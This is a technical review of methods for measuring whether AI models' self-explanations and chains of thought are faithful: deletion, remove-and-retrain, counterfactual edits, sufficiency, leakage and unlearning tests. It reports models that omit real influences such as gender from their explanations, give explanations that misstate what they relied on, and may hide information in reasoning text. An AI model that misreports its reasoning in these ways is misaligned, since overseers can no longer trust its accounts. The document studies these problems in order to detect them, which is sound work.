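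Some scores make the newer model look nearly perfect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that equals 1 minus the share of all questions on which the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention why. The older model would get 1 − 240/1,000 = 0.76 and the newer one 1 − 6/1,000 = 0.994, even though they are equally likely to report a hint that influences them. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the cause when the answer changed. Evaluators should also report the number of changed answers.

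A model that resists planted hints may still be swayed by influences it doesn't report. In the dilemma about a car with failed brakes, which contained no planted hint, gender affected the choices of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but neither model mentioned it. For models that ignore hints, evaluators will find more unreported influences by varying details already in the question, as Matton and colleagues did, than by writing more misleading suggestions.

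## Removing the evidence the explanation cites

An evaluator can also test an explanation by removing the evidence it cites and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers ran such deletion tests on saliency maps long before language models could explain their answers. But removing part of an input puts it out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. The answer may therefore change because the model lost information it needed, or only because the input is unfamiliar.

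### Lost information or a strange input

The usual deletion test for a saliency map replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral colour and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a steep fall does not necessarily mean the removed pixels were important. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%.

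So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information. Only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost came from missing information, and the rest came from showing the network pictures unlike any it had trained on.

Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), has five steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
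3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.
5. Compare the result with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector.

A lower accuracy is better, because it means that the map found pixels the new network couldn't do without. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies (in per cent) on three collections of photographs were:

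| Ranking used to remove pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

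The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did even worse on the bird and food images. With gradient maps, it left accuracy on Birdsnap at 65.02%, almost the same as when nothing was removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that clearly beat random, also use noisy copies, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

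Part of the difference comes from the sign of the scores. A pixel with a large negative score can matter as much as one with a large positive score, but a ranking from highest to lowest puts it last. Squaring the scores fixes this by removing the sign. Squaring alone moved the three basic methods from worse than a random ranking to slightly better, so it explains only a small part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues did not explain the rest.

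### What the retrained network measures

Retraining creates a new problem because the network being tested is no longer the one that the maps explain. Suppose each patient's record gives both age and year of birth, and the diagnosis model uses only age. An accurate explanation cites age. If the evaluator deletes age and retrains, the new model learns to use year of birth and its accuracy stays the same, so the accurate explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can have this effect, which is partly why they test several levels of removal. Accuracy should drop sharply once every feature carrying the same information has been removed.

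Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. Only 4 of the 16 features depend on the label, but all 16 contain noise from a common source. They ranked the other 12 features first and treated this as the worst possible explanation. Deleting those 12 quickly ruined a linear model that they had not retrained, while retrained models lost no accuracy. They count this in favour of retraining. But the best linear model for this data gives weight to the 12 features, because it uses them to subtract the shared noise. The original model therefore did depend on them, and retraining removed that dependence.

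The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the answer. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, credit Rong and colleagues (2022) with identifying this problem, known as mask leakage. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the map scores badly even though it is accurate. The same could happen with patient records. If an explanation method cites age for every positive diagnosis and chest pain for every negative one, a retrained model can get every diagnosis right by checking which entry is blank.

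Song and colleagues' own objection is that a map can get a better score without containing more information about the model. They blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that uses only the map, not the model or the image. By a result called the data processing inequality, such a step cannot add information:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here A is the original map, Ã is the blurred one, X is the image, and Z is the model and the attribution method. I(Z; A | X) measures how much information the map gives about Z when the image is known.

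Blurring nevertheless lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the test score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A second filter, which replaces each value in the map with the highest one nearby, improved the test score in 74. Rong and colleagues had proposed a variant of the test, ROAD, to reduce mask leakage, but the two filters improved its scores about as often (78 and 76 of 81).

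These results alone don't prove that the scores are wrong, because blurring can make a map more accurate by removing noise, even though it adds no information. A comparison of two random masks is stronger evidence. On CUB-200, a bird photograph dataset, Song and colleagues removed 90% of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask depends on the model, but retrained accuracy was 62.0% with the scattered pixels and 5.3% with the rectangle. This is because neighbouring pixels make up for scattered losses, while a large rectangle can cover the whole bird.

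ROAR therefore favours maps that remove solid regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of these two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report each map's smoothness along with its score. A random mask of the same size and shape as the method's own, such as the mask for a different image, would be a fairer control than scattered pixels.

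### Redacting the words a model names

To test a self-explanation, an evaluator can ask the model which words mattered and then remove them. Madsen and colleagues did this in three separate conversations. In the first, the model classified a text. In the second, it listed the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". They then replaced those words with a redaction marker and asked for the classification again in the third conversation. The prompt explained the marker and allowed the answer "unknown". They counted the explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text.

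They also had the model redact the text itself. The tasks were judging film reviews (IMDB), answering questions about children's stories (MCTest), answering simple artificial questions about where someone is (bAbI-1), and deciding whether one text implies another (RTE). The results depended heavily on both the model and the task:

- Llama 2 70B gave faithful word lists only on bAbI-1 and RTE. Its own redactions gave nearly identical results.
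- Mistral 7B was much better than every other model at listing the important words in film reviews.
- Falcon 40B did best at redacting film reviews and stories, but was worse than the much smaller Falcon 7B on bAbI-1.
- Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B gave poor word lists.

Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't trust self-explanations in general, since a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another.

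The tasks differ in how much evidence a text repeats. A bAbI-1 question usually depends on two words, a person and a place, so a short list can cover all the evidence. A film review may express the same opinion twenty times, so removing five words leaves plenty. When the model fails the test on a review, the five words may still have influenced its answer. But the model was asked for words without which nobody could tell the sentiment, so its list was still wrong.

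A model can also pass the test easily by giving a long list. In one example, Llama 2 70B had to decide whether a news item implied that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage capacity to 250MB. It listed "Microsoft", "Hotmail", "storage capacity" and "250MB", along with three rivals, "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos". With all of these removed, it answered "unknown", so the list passed, although the rivals' names probably contributed nothing. A model could even pass by redacting the whole text, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. An evaluator can find the unnecessary words by restoring the listed words one at a time.

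Redaction markers raise the same difficulty as grey pixels. The model might answer "unknown" because the text has many gaps, regardless of which words are missing. Madsen and colleagues checked that the instruction about redaction barely changed accuracy on intact texts. They also argue that a model's own redactions are natural inputs for it, so similar results from both kinds of redaction suggest that the markers do no harm. But both kinds put the same markers in the text. One could test the effect of the markers directly by redacting an equal number of words that the model had not named.

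### Comparing word lists with attributions

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, included that control. They masked the words a model named or an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how often the model's answer changed. One task was to name a person's occupation from a short medical biography. The other was to say whether the first sentence in a pair from e-SNLI implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

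At first the test hardly worked on the sentence pairs. Masking every word of both sentences changed only 2.3% of the answers from Mistral 7B and 0.3% of those from Llama 2 7B. These models gave nearly the same answer to every pair, so no explanation could have passed. Evaluators can easily check whether a deletion test can detect anything by masking the whole input.

GPT-3.5 did respond to the sentences, but the effect of masking the words it named depended on how many it could name. With no limit, masking them changed 74% to 77% of its answers, depending on the prompt. When it could name at most a fifth of the words, masking them changed 41% to 44%, compared with 41% for random words.

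Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the three open models on each task, so that their answers depended on the text, and repeated the test. This table gives the percentage of answers that changed on the sentence pairs. In every row but the last, they limited the number of masked words to the number that human annotators had marked:

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
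| Random | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Named by the model (better of two prompts) | 40.3 | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| Largest gradients | 52.7 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| Largest attention weights | 48.0 | 61.0 | 48.7 |
| Marked by people | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| All | 66.3 | 63.0 | 77.3 |

Masking the words Mistral listed changed 40.3% of its answers, only 8 points more than masking random words did. The increase over random words was 20 points for words selected using gradients and 34 points for masking everything. For Llama 2, masking the model's own list changed about as many answers as masking the words selected using gradients.

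On the biographies, the models' own lists did as well as the gradients or slightly better. Removing the evidence the models listed changed 16% to 19% of the answers, compared with 14% to 18% for the evidence the gradients identified. Attribution therefore had an advantage on only one of the two tasks, although Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that it is generally more faithful.

Masking the words that human annotators chose changed more answers than masking the words the models chose, for all three models and on both tasks. The annotators had marked the words that supported the correct answer, without access to the models. Their words are a control explanation that the self-explanations did not outperform. All three models have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

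### Why retraining rarely carries over

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary texts makes its answers depend on the text, but masked texts remain just as unfamiliar to it. The equivalent of ROAR would be to redact the words the explanations name throughout the training data and train a new language model on the result. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered sets of images and trained five networks on each. Training a large language model that many times would be too expensive, and outside evaluators don't have a proprietary model's training data.

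Retraining also would not remove knowledge the model got from elsewhere. Suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is and cites a passage that says it is in Paris. If the evaluator deletes "Paris" from the passage, the model can still answer from memory. Yet it may have taken its original answer from the passage, just as the diagnosis model used the age when the year of birth was also available. Fine-tuning on redacted passages would only teach the model to rely more on its memory.

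Some explanations also cite only things that an evaluator cannot remove, such as general knowledge or a judgement that the whole situation is ambiguous. Evaluators can delete or alter steps in a chain of thought instead, but that tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not on the evidence.

One alternative to retraining is to replace the evidence with something natural. For example, changing a patient's age from 72 to 34 leaves a complete, ordinary medical record. But the result depends on the replacement. Changing the age to 70 instead might not affect the answer, even if the model relies heavily on age. And replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" in a film review adds new evidence, so it could flip the answer even if "excellent" had contributed little. Trying several replacements, including neutral ones, reduces both problems.

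If the evaluator has to delete words, deleting random words as a control shows how much of the effect comes from the deletion itself. The random words should match the named ones in number and kind, because deleting "the" does less damage than deleting an adjective. They should also match in arrangement, so if the model named a whole sentence, the control should be another whole sentence, just as a rectangle of pixels needs another rectangle as its control.

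Before asking for explanations, the evaluator can also fine-tune an open model once on texts with random words masked. The model becomes familiar with masked texts, and because the masks are random, it doesn't learn to link their positions to the answer. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that explained its answers. One round of training is enough for every explanation method. But the results apply to the fine-tuned model, and the original might explain itself differently.

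### Edits that the model writes itself

A counterfactual written by the model also replaces the evidence with natural text, but the model chooses that text itself. Madsen and colleagues tested whether these edits flipped the model's answer, in addition to testing redactions. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon did badly on every task.

An explanation can pass this test while revealing very little about what the model relied on. For example, Llama 2 70B rated a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly as negative. The review called the film awful and complained that it seemed to be set in America. Asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, the model wrote an almost entirely new one, which called the film thrilling and a must-see. The model then rated the new review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. But any reader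 would call the new review positive, and the rewrite doesn't show which parts of the old one had mattered.

An edit should therefore be minimal as well as valid, but nobody can search all possible reviews for the smallest edit that works. In their 2025 study of self-written counterfactuals, Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables of data. Their heart disease data had 11 ages, 2 sexes, 8 blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, which make 1,936 possible patients. They asked each model to diagnose all of them, so they could look up the closest patient with the opposite diagnosis. They did the same for incomes and house prices.

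They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides each feature's change by that feature's range and averages the results over all features. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 150, and the smallest edit that would change the model's diagnosis is to lower it to 130. If blood pressure has a range of 70 and is one of four features, the distance is (20/70)/4 = 0.07. If the model proposes 110 instead, the distance is 0.14, so the excess distance is 0.07. An excess distance of 1 would mean overshooting by the full range on every feature.

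The researchers asked for counterfactuals in two ways, first with no restriction and then with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work. The second prompt explained how they would measure distance. The results for heart disease, with excess distance averaged over the valid edits only, were:

| Model | Valid, no restriction | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance |
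|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.19 | 32% | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 0.41 | 34% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19% | 0.005 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.021 |

When the prompt didn't ask for the smallest change, the models tended to make larger edits than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest value of every feature in 46% of cases. Such an edit is valid but uninformative, like removing all three risk factors from the toy patient. When the prompt did ask for the smallest change, the models' edits were usually too small to flip the answer. The highest share of valid edits on any dataset was 67%, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on incomes. The models found the exact smallest edit 3% of the time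 with the first prompt and 15% of the time when asked for the smallest change.

An invalid edit is the worse failure because it is a false statement about what the model would do. For example, a patient who lowered their blood pressure to the value the model gave would get the same diagnosis.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the models' edits were invalid. They ruled out unstable answers, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits on the income data stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out poor arithmetic, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses 98% to 100% of the time. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer, with a six-step plan, raised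 validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

### Larger models and repeated attempts

Newer results on text look more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on whether one sentence implies another. They asked for minimal edits and measured how often the edit flipped the model's own answer. Six of the models show the trend:

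| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and their test required the model to predict exactly where its answer would change. Editing a film review doesn't require that, because swapping a few strong words takes the review well past the point where the answer flips. Flip rates on text may therefore measure how well a model writes and classifies more than how well it predicts its own behavior. An evaluator could check this by giving the same edited texts to a different model.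 If they flip that model's answer just as often, they show little that is specific to the first model.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit stayed to the original text and how much of it fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. When they prompted the model to first list the words behind its answer and then change only those, the edits were usually smaller and matched the human evidence more closely. This made the explanations more plausible but not reliably more faithful. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in 9, including all six involving the three largest Qwen models.

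If validity is the only concern, the evaluator can let the model try again. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that self-written counterfactuals often fail to change the answer, in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They solved this by sampling many candidates at a high temperature and keeping those that worked, and they give a formula for how many attempts to expect. For example, if each attempt independently had a 25% chance of working, 11 attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one valid edit (1 − 0.75¹¹). The whole procedure was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

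The edits that pass testing are true statements about the model, but the evaluator knows this only from testing them. The model only suggests candidates, which another model could also do. To assess whether a model can explain itself, an evaluator should therefore report how often the model's first attempt is valid, since a user who asks for an explanation usually gets one unchecked attempt.

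## Testing whether the explanation is sufficient and whether the answer depends on it

Deletion tests check whether an answer needs the evidence the explanation cites. An explanation is sufficient if what it states determines the answer, whatever else varies. Suppose a diagnosis is positive when a patient has either chest pain or high cholesterol. For a patient with both, chest pain is sufficient, but deleting it doesn't change the diagnosis. An explanation that cites only chest pain would fail a deletion test but pass a sufficiency test.

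### Holding the cited features fixed

To test an attribution for sufficiency, the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring features at their original values, varies the rest and counts how often the output stays the same. For the toy patient with all three risk factors, if age is held fixed, the diagnosis is positive for all four combinations of the other two factors, so age has a sufficiency of 1. If chest pain and cholesterol are held fixed instead, the diagnosis depends on age. If half of such patients have the age factor, chest pain and cholesterol together have a sufficiency of 0.5.

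*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives the general definition, which comes from Dasgupta and colleagues:

sufficiency = Pr[f(z) = f(x)]

Here f is the model, x is the original input, and z is an input drawn at random from those that the explanation also fits. The result depends on how common each z is. If nine in ten patients with chest pain and high cholesterol also have the age factor, the explanation that leaves out age scores 0.9, although the model hasn't changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful under every distribution of inputs. Such an explanation must be wrong about some inputs, and it becomes less faithful as those inputs become more common.

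Necessity and sufficiency tests also work on self-explanations that name specific factors. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applied both tests to the three factors that Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranked as most important to their own outputs. Lower-ranked factors had lower scores, and the pattern was the same whether the researchers blanked out a factor or replaced it with a contrasting value. But stronger changes gave higher necessity scores, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how the factor was changed.

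### When the choice of features gives away the answer

A sufficiency test can go wrong if the evaluator looks at which features an explanation cites as well as their values, because the choice of features can itself reveal the answer. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call this encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They imagine a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia or a cold by citing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the diagnosis from the feature cited.

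It can also happen with features that do matter. Suppose doctors want to predict whether a patient with chest pain will get worse. They have a heart scan, a chest X-ray and a troponin test, which detects heart damage. Each result is abnormal in half of patients, independently of the others. If troponin is abnormal, the heart scan predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time and the X-ray is irrelevant. If troponin is normal, it's the other way round. The explanation method cites whichever of the two images is relevant and never mentions troponin.

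Among all patients with an abnormal heart scan, 70% get worse (half of them at 90% and half at 50%). Among patients for whom the method cites an abnormal heart scan, 90% do. The extra 20 points come from the fact that the method chose the scan, which reveals the troponin result. In symbols, an explanation that cites features v with values a is encoding if

P(y | x_v = a, the method chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

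where y is the outcome. To explain a model and not the data, y should be the model's output.

Remove and retrain gives this explanation the best possible score, because the results left over after removing the relevant image contain no information about the outcome. An earlier measure, EVAL-X, does better by predicting the outcome from the cited values alone, without using the fact that the method chose them. Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X. The penalty is the information that the choice adds, multiplied by a constant, which they set to 20. For the chest pain example, the scores are:

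| What the explanation cites | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Troponin only | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| The relevant image only | −0.44 | −2.48 |

The scores are average log probabilities, and a coin toss would score −0.69. EVAL-X correctly ranks the complete explanation first. But among explanations that cite only one result, it gives the best score to the one that encodes. With STRIPE-X, a score below that of a coin toss is a sign of encoding.

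Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test Llama 3 on artificial film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama had to judge the film and select all the words it based its judgement on. When a review described a resplendent day and a hollow film, Llama selected only "hollow" if the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" if it ended with the instruction to reverse the adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama selected the right adjective but not the ending, which determined which adjective was right. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

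A person asked to pick out the important words might also say "hollow" and take the ending for granted. But a reader of that explanation would wrongly expect the judgement to stay negative whatever the ending. The study covers one model and one kind of sentence, so it can't show how common encoding is in ordinary word lists.

### Rationales that restate the answer

A natural-language explanation can give away the answer more directly than a feature attribution. For example, someone who reads "The patient's signs all point to heart disease" can name the diagnosis without learning which signs mattered. This is called leakage, and it inflates any score based on how well an observer predicts the model's output from the explanation.

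Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They trained a small language model, T5, as the observer and had it predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the output right from the explanation alone. The score is the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input, calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then averaged:

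LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 50% to 45%. The overall gain is 24.7 points, but the leakage-adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (28 − 5)/2 = 11.5 points.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time on sentence pairs. Good reasons usually point to the conclusion. The faithful explanation in the toy case, "The patient is elderly, and age alone decides", also leaks. At a leakage rate of 97%, the other 3% of explanations determine half the score, so a few dozen unusual ones can change it a lot.

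Testing with counterfactual inputs avoids most of this problem, because an explanation that only restates the original answer does little to help an observer predict the answer to a different input.

### Letting the model write the other inputs

An attribution makes clear what to hold fixed and what to vary. For free text, the evaluator has to decide which other inputs the explanation would also fit. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, give that job to the model itself. Their test of self-consistent sufficiency, SCSuff, has five steps:

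1. The model answers a question.
2. It explains the answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. It answers each of these with the original prompt.
5. The evaluator compares the new distribution of answers with the original one.

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and cites chest pain and high cholesterol. The evaluator asks it to describe other patients who fit this explanation, and it describes some old ones and some young ones. If it then diagnoses heart disease only in the old ones, its explanation was not sufficient by the model's own standards. The evaluator didn't have to suspect age in advance, whereas a hint test can only detect the influence of a hint that someone planted.

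Nguyen and colleagues justify this choice of inputs with a theorem. If the model's output varies across the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another. In the toy model, citing chest pain and high cholesterol is sufficient only if every patient with both also has the age factor. A sufficiency score for free text is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator states where the alternative inputs come from.

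Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models had chosen the alternatives themselves. SCSuff scores agreed with targeted perturbation tests where both applied. The scores were only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy and the uncertainty of the model's answers, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give more sufficient explanations. The model's internal state at the final token also predicted the highest and lowest scores, which might let evaluators flag insufficient explanations with less computation.

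A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. If the model associates chest pain and high cholesterol with old age, it may describe only old patients, so an explanation that omits age could pass because age never varies. An explanation could also pass by restating the diagnosis, since the model would probably respond with obviously ill patients, or by copying the whole patient record. SCSuff therefore needs a check for leakage and some limit on length. Failures need a quick check too, because the model might have written inputs that don't fit its explanation.

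### Corrupting the chain of thought

Unlike a saliency map, a chain of thought can influence the answer, so an evaluator can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut it off after a given sentence and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the later steps made no difference |
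| Added mistake | Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring its reasoning |
| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the beginning, then let the first model continue | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording may carry hidden information |
| Filler | Replace the text with a row of dots | Accuracy beats that with no reasoning, so the extra computation helps whatever the text says |

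The model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, and its reasoning averaged about four sentences. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model clearly used the altered step, since it went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

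Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every task, and filler never raised it. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that the reasoning doesn't carry hidden messages and that extra computation alone doesn't help. They note that long rows of dots are unlike the model's training data, which may be why accuracy fell slightly on some tasks. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) avoids that problem by using text similar to the model's training data, and also concludes that content matters rather than length.

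The effects of truncating the text and adding mistakes to it varied widely between tasks. The scores below are 0 if the answer never changes. They are higher if the answer changes more often and if truncations or mistakes later in the text still change it.

| Task | Truncation | Added mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
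| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answers on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. On the logic questions, answers depended quite heavily on the reasoning without becoming more accurate.

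On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, answers depended less on the reasoning as models grew and as sums became easier. Larger models probably depend on it less because they already know more of the answers. A low score on easy questions may therefore reflect the questions more than the explanations, so an evaluator should choose questions that the model can't answer without reasoning.

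### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If a model gives the same answer after its chain of thought is corrupted, it may not have used the text. It may also have recomputed the missing step, or detected the mistake and rightly disregarded it. *Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that seem to have the answer before they generate any reasoning, and so answer correctly even when given misleading reasoning.

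Reasoning can be accurate even when the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model immediately bases the toy diagnosis on the patient's age, writes "the patient is elderly, so the diagnosis is positive", and gives the same diagnosis when the evaluator deletes that sentence. The sentence correctly identifies the cause of the diagnosis, so in Cheah and colleagues' terms the reasoning has explanatory faithfulness but lacks causal faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues also accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

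A changed answer can also mislead the evaluator. A model might usually reach its answer by some unstated route, then drop that route when the prompt contains a confident mistake. The evaluator would conclude that the model relies on its reasoning, even though the mistake caused that reliance.

Later studies have also changed what the filler test measures. Lanham and colleagues measured whether dots improved accuracy, whereas Zaman and Srivastava counted reasoning as faithful if replacing it with dots changed the answer. The second version is effectively a truncation test, and an unchanged answer is ambiguous in the same way, so results from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

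### Unlearning one step at a time

Deleting a sentence from the prompt leaves the knowledge behind it in the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove that knowledge. They collect a chain of thought, split it into sentences, and fine-tune a separate copy of the model to unlearn each one. They ask each copy for the answer directly, with no reasoning. They count a sentence as faithful if unlearning it changes the answer, and a whole chain as faithful if it contains at least one such sentence.

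Like remove and retrain, the method changes a model's parameters. But it makes a small change to the model that wrote the explanation and leaves the rest of its knowledge in place, instead of training a new network on altered data. In each layer, it updates only the one set of weights where earlier work suggests models store facts. It also targets only content words, such as nouns and verbs. Without that restriction, the models often lost the ability to write out reasoning.

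Three controls check that the change is precise. Efficacy measures how far the probability of the unlearned sentence falls. The average fall was between 19% and 72%, depending on the model and dataset. Specificity is the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset that stay the same, and it was between 95% and 99.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, is the third control and never fell by more than 0.3 points.

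Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning with the added-mistake test on four small models. They used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first after unlearning and then after an added mistake:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
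| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the gap was widest on the science questions (ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA). This fits the idea that models can often restore a fact that is missing or wrong in the text, and that corruption tests therefore miss some faithful reasoning.

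Some of the changes may still be side effects. If unlearning one sentence changes 3% of the answers to other questions, a chain of five sentences has about a 14% chance of at least one change from damage alone (1 − 0.97⁵). That is well below most of the figures in the table, though not far below Phi-3's 22%. Tutek and colleagues also found that stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.935). They read this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but greater damage would produce the same pattern.

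If unlearning doesn't change the answer, the explanation may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer. So Tutek and colleagues treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes they count are not side effects.

They also asked people to rate how well each step supported the answer in a sample of 100 cases. These ratings were a poor guide to which steps mattered, since their correlation with the effect of unlearning was only 0.15, or 0.27 without the steps whose removal made the original answer more likely.

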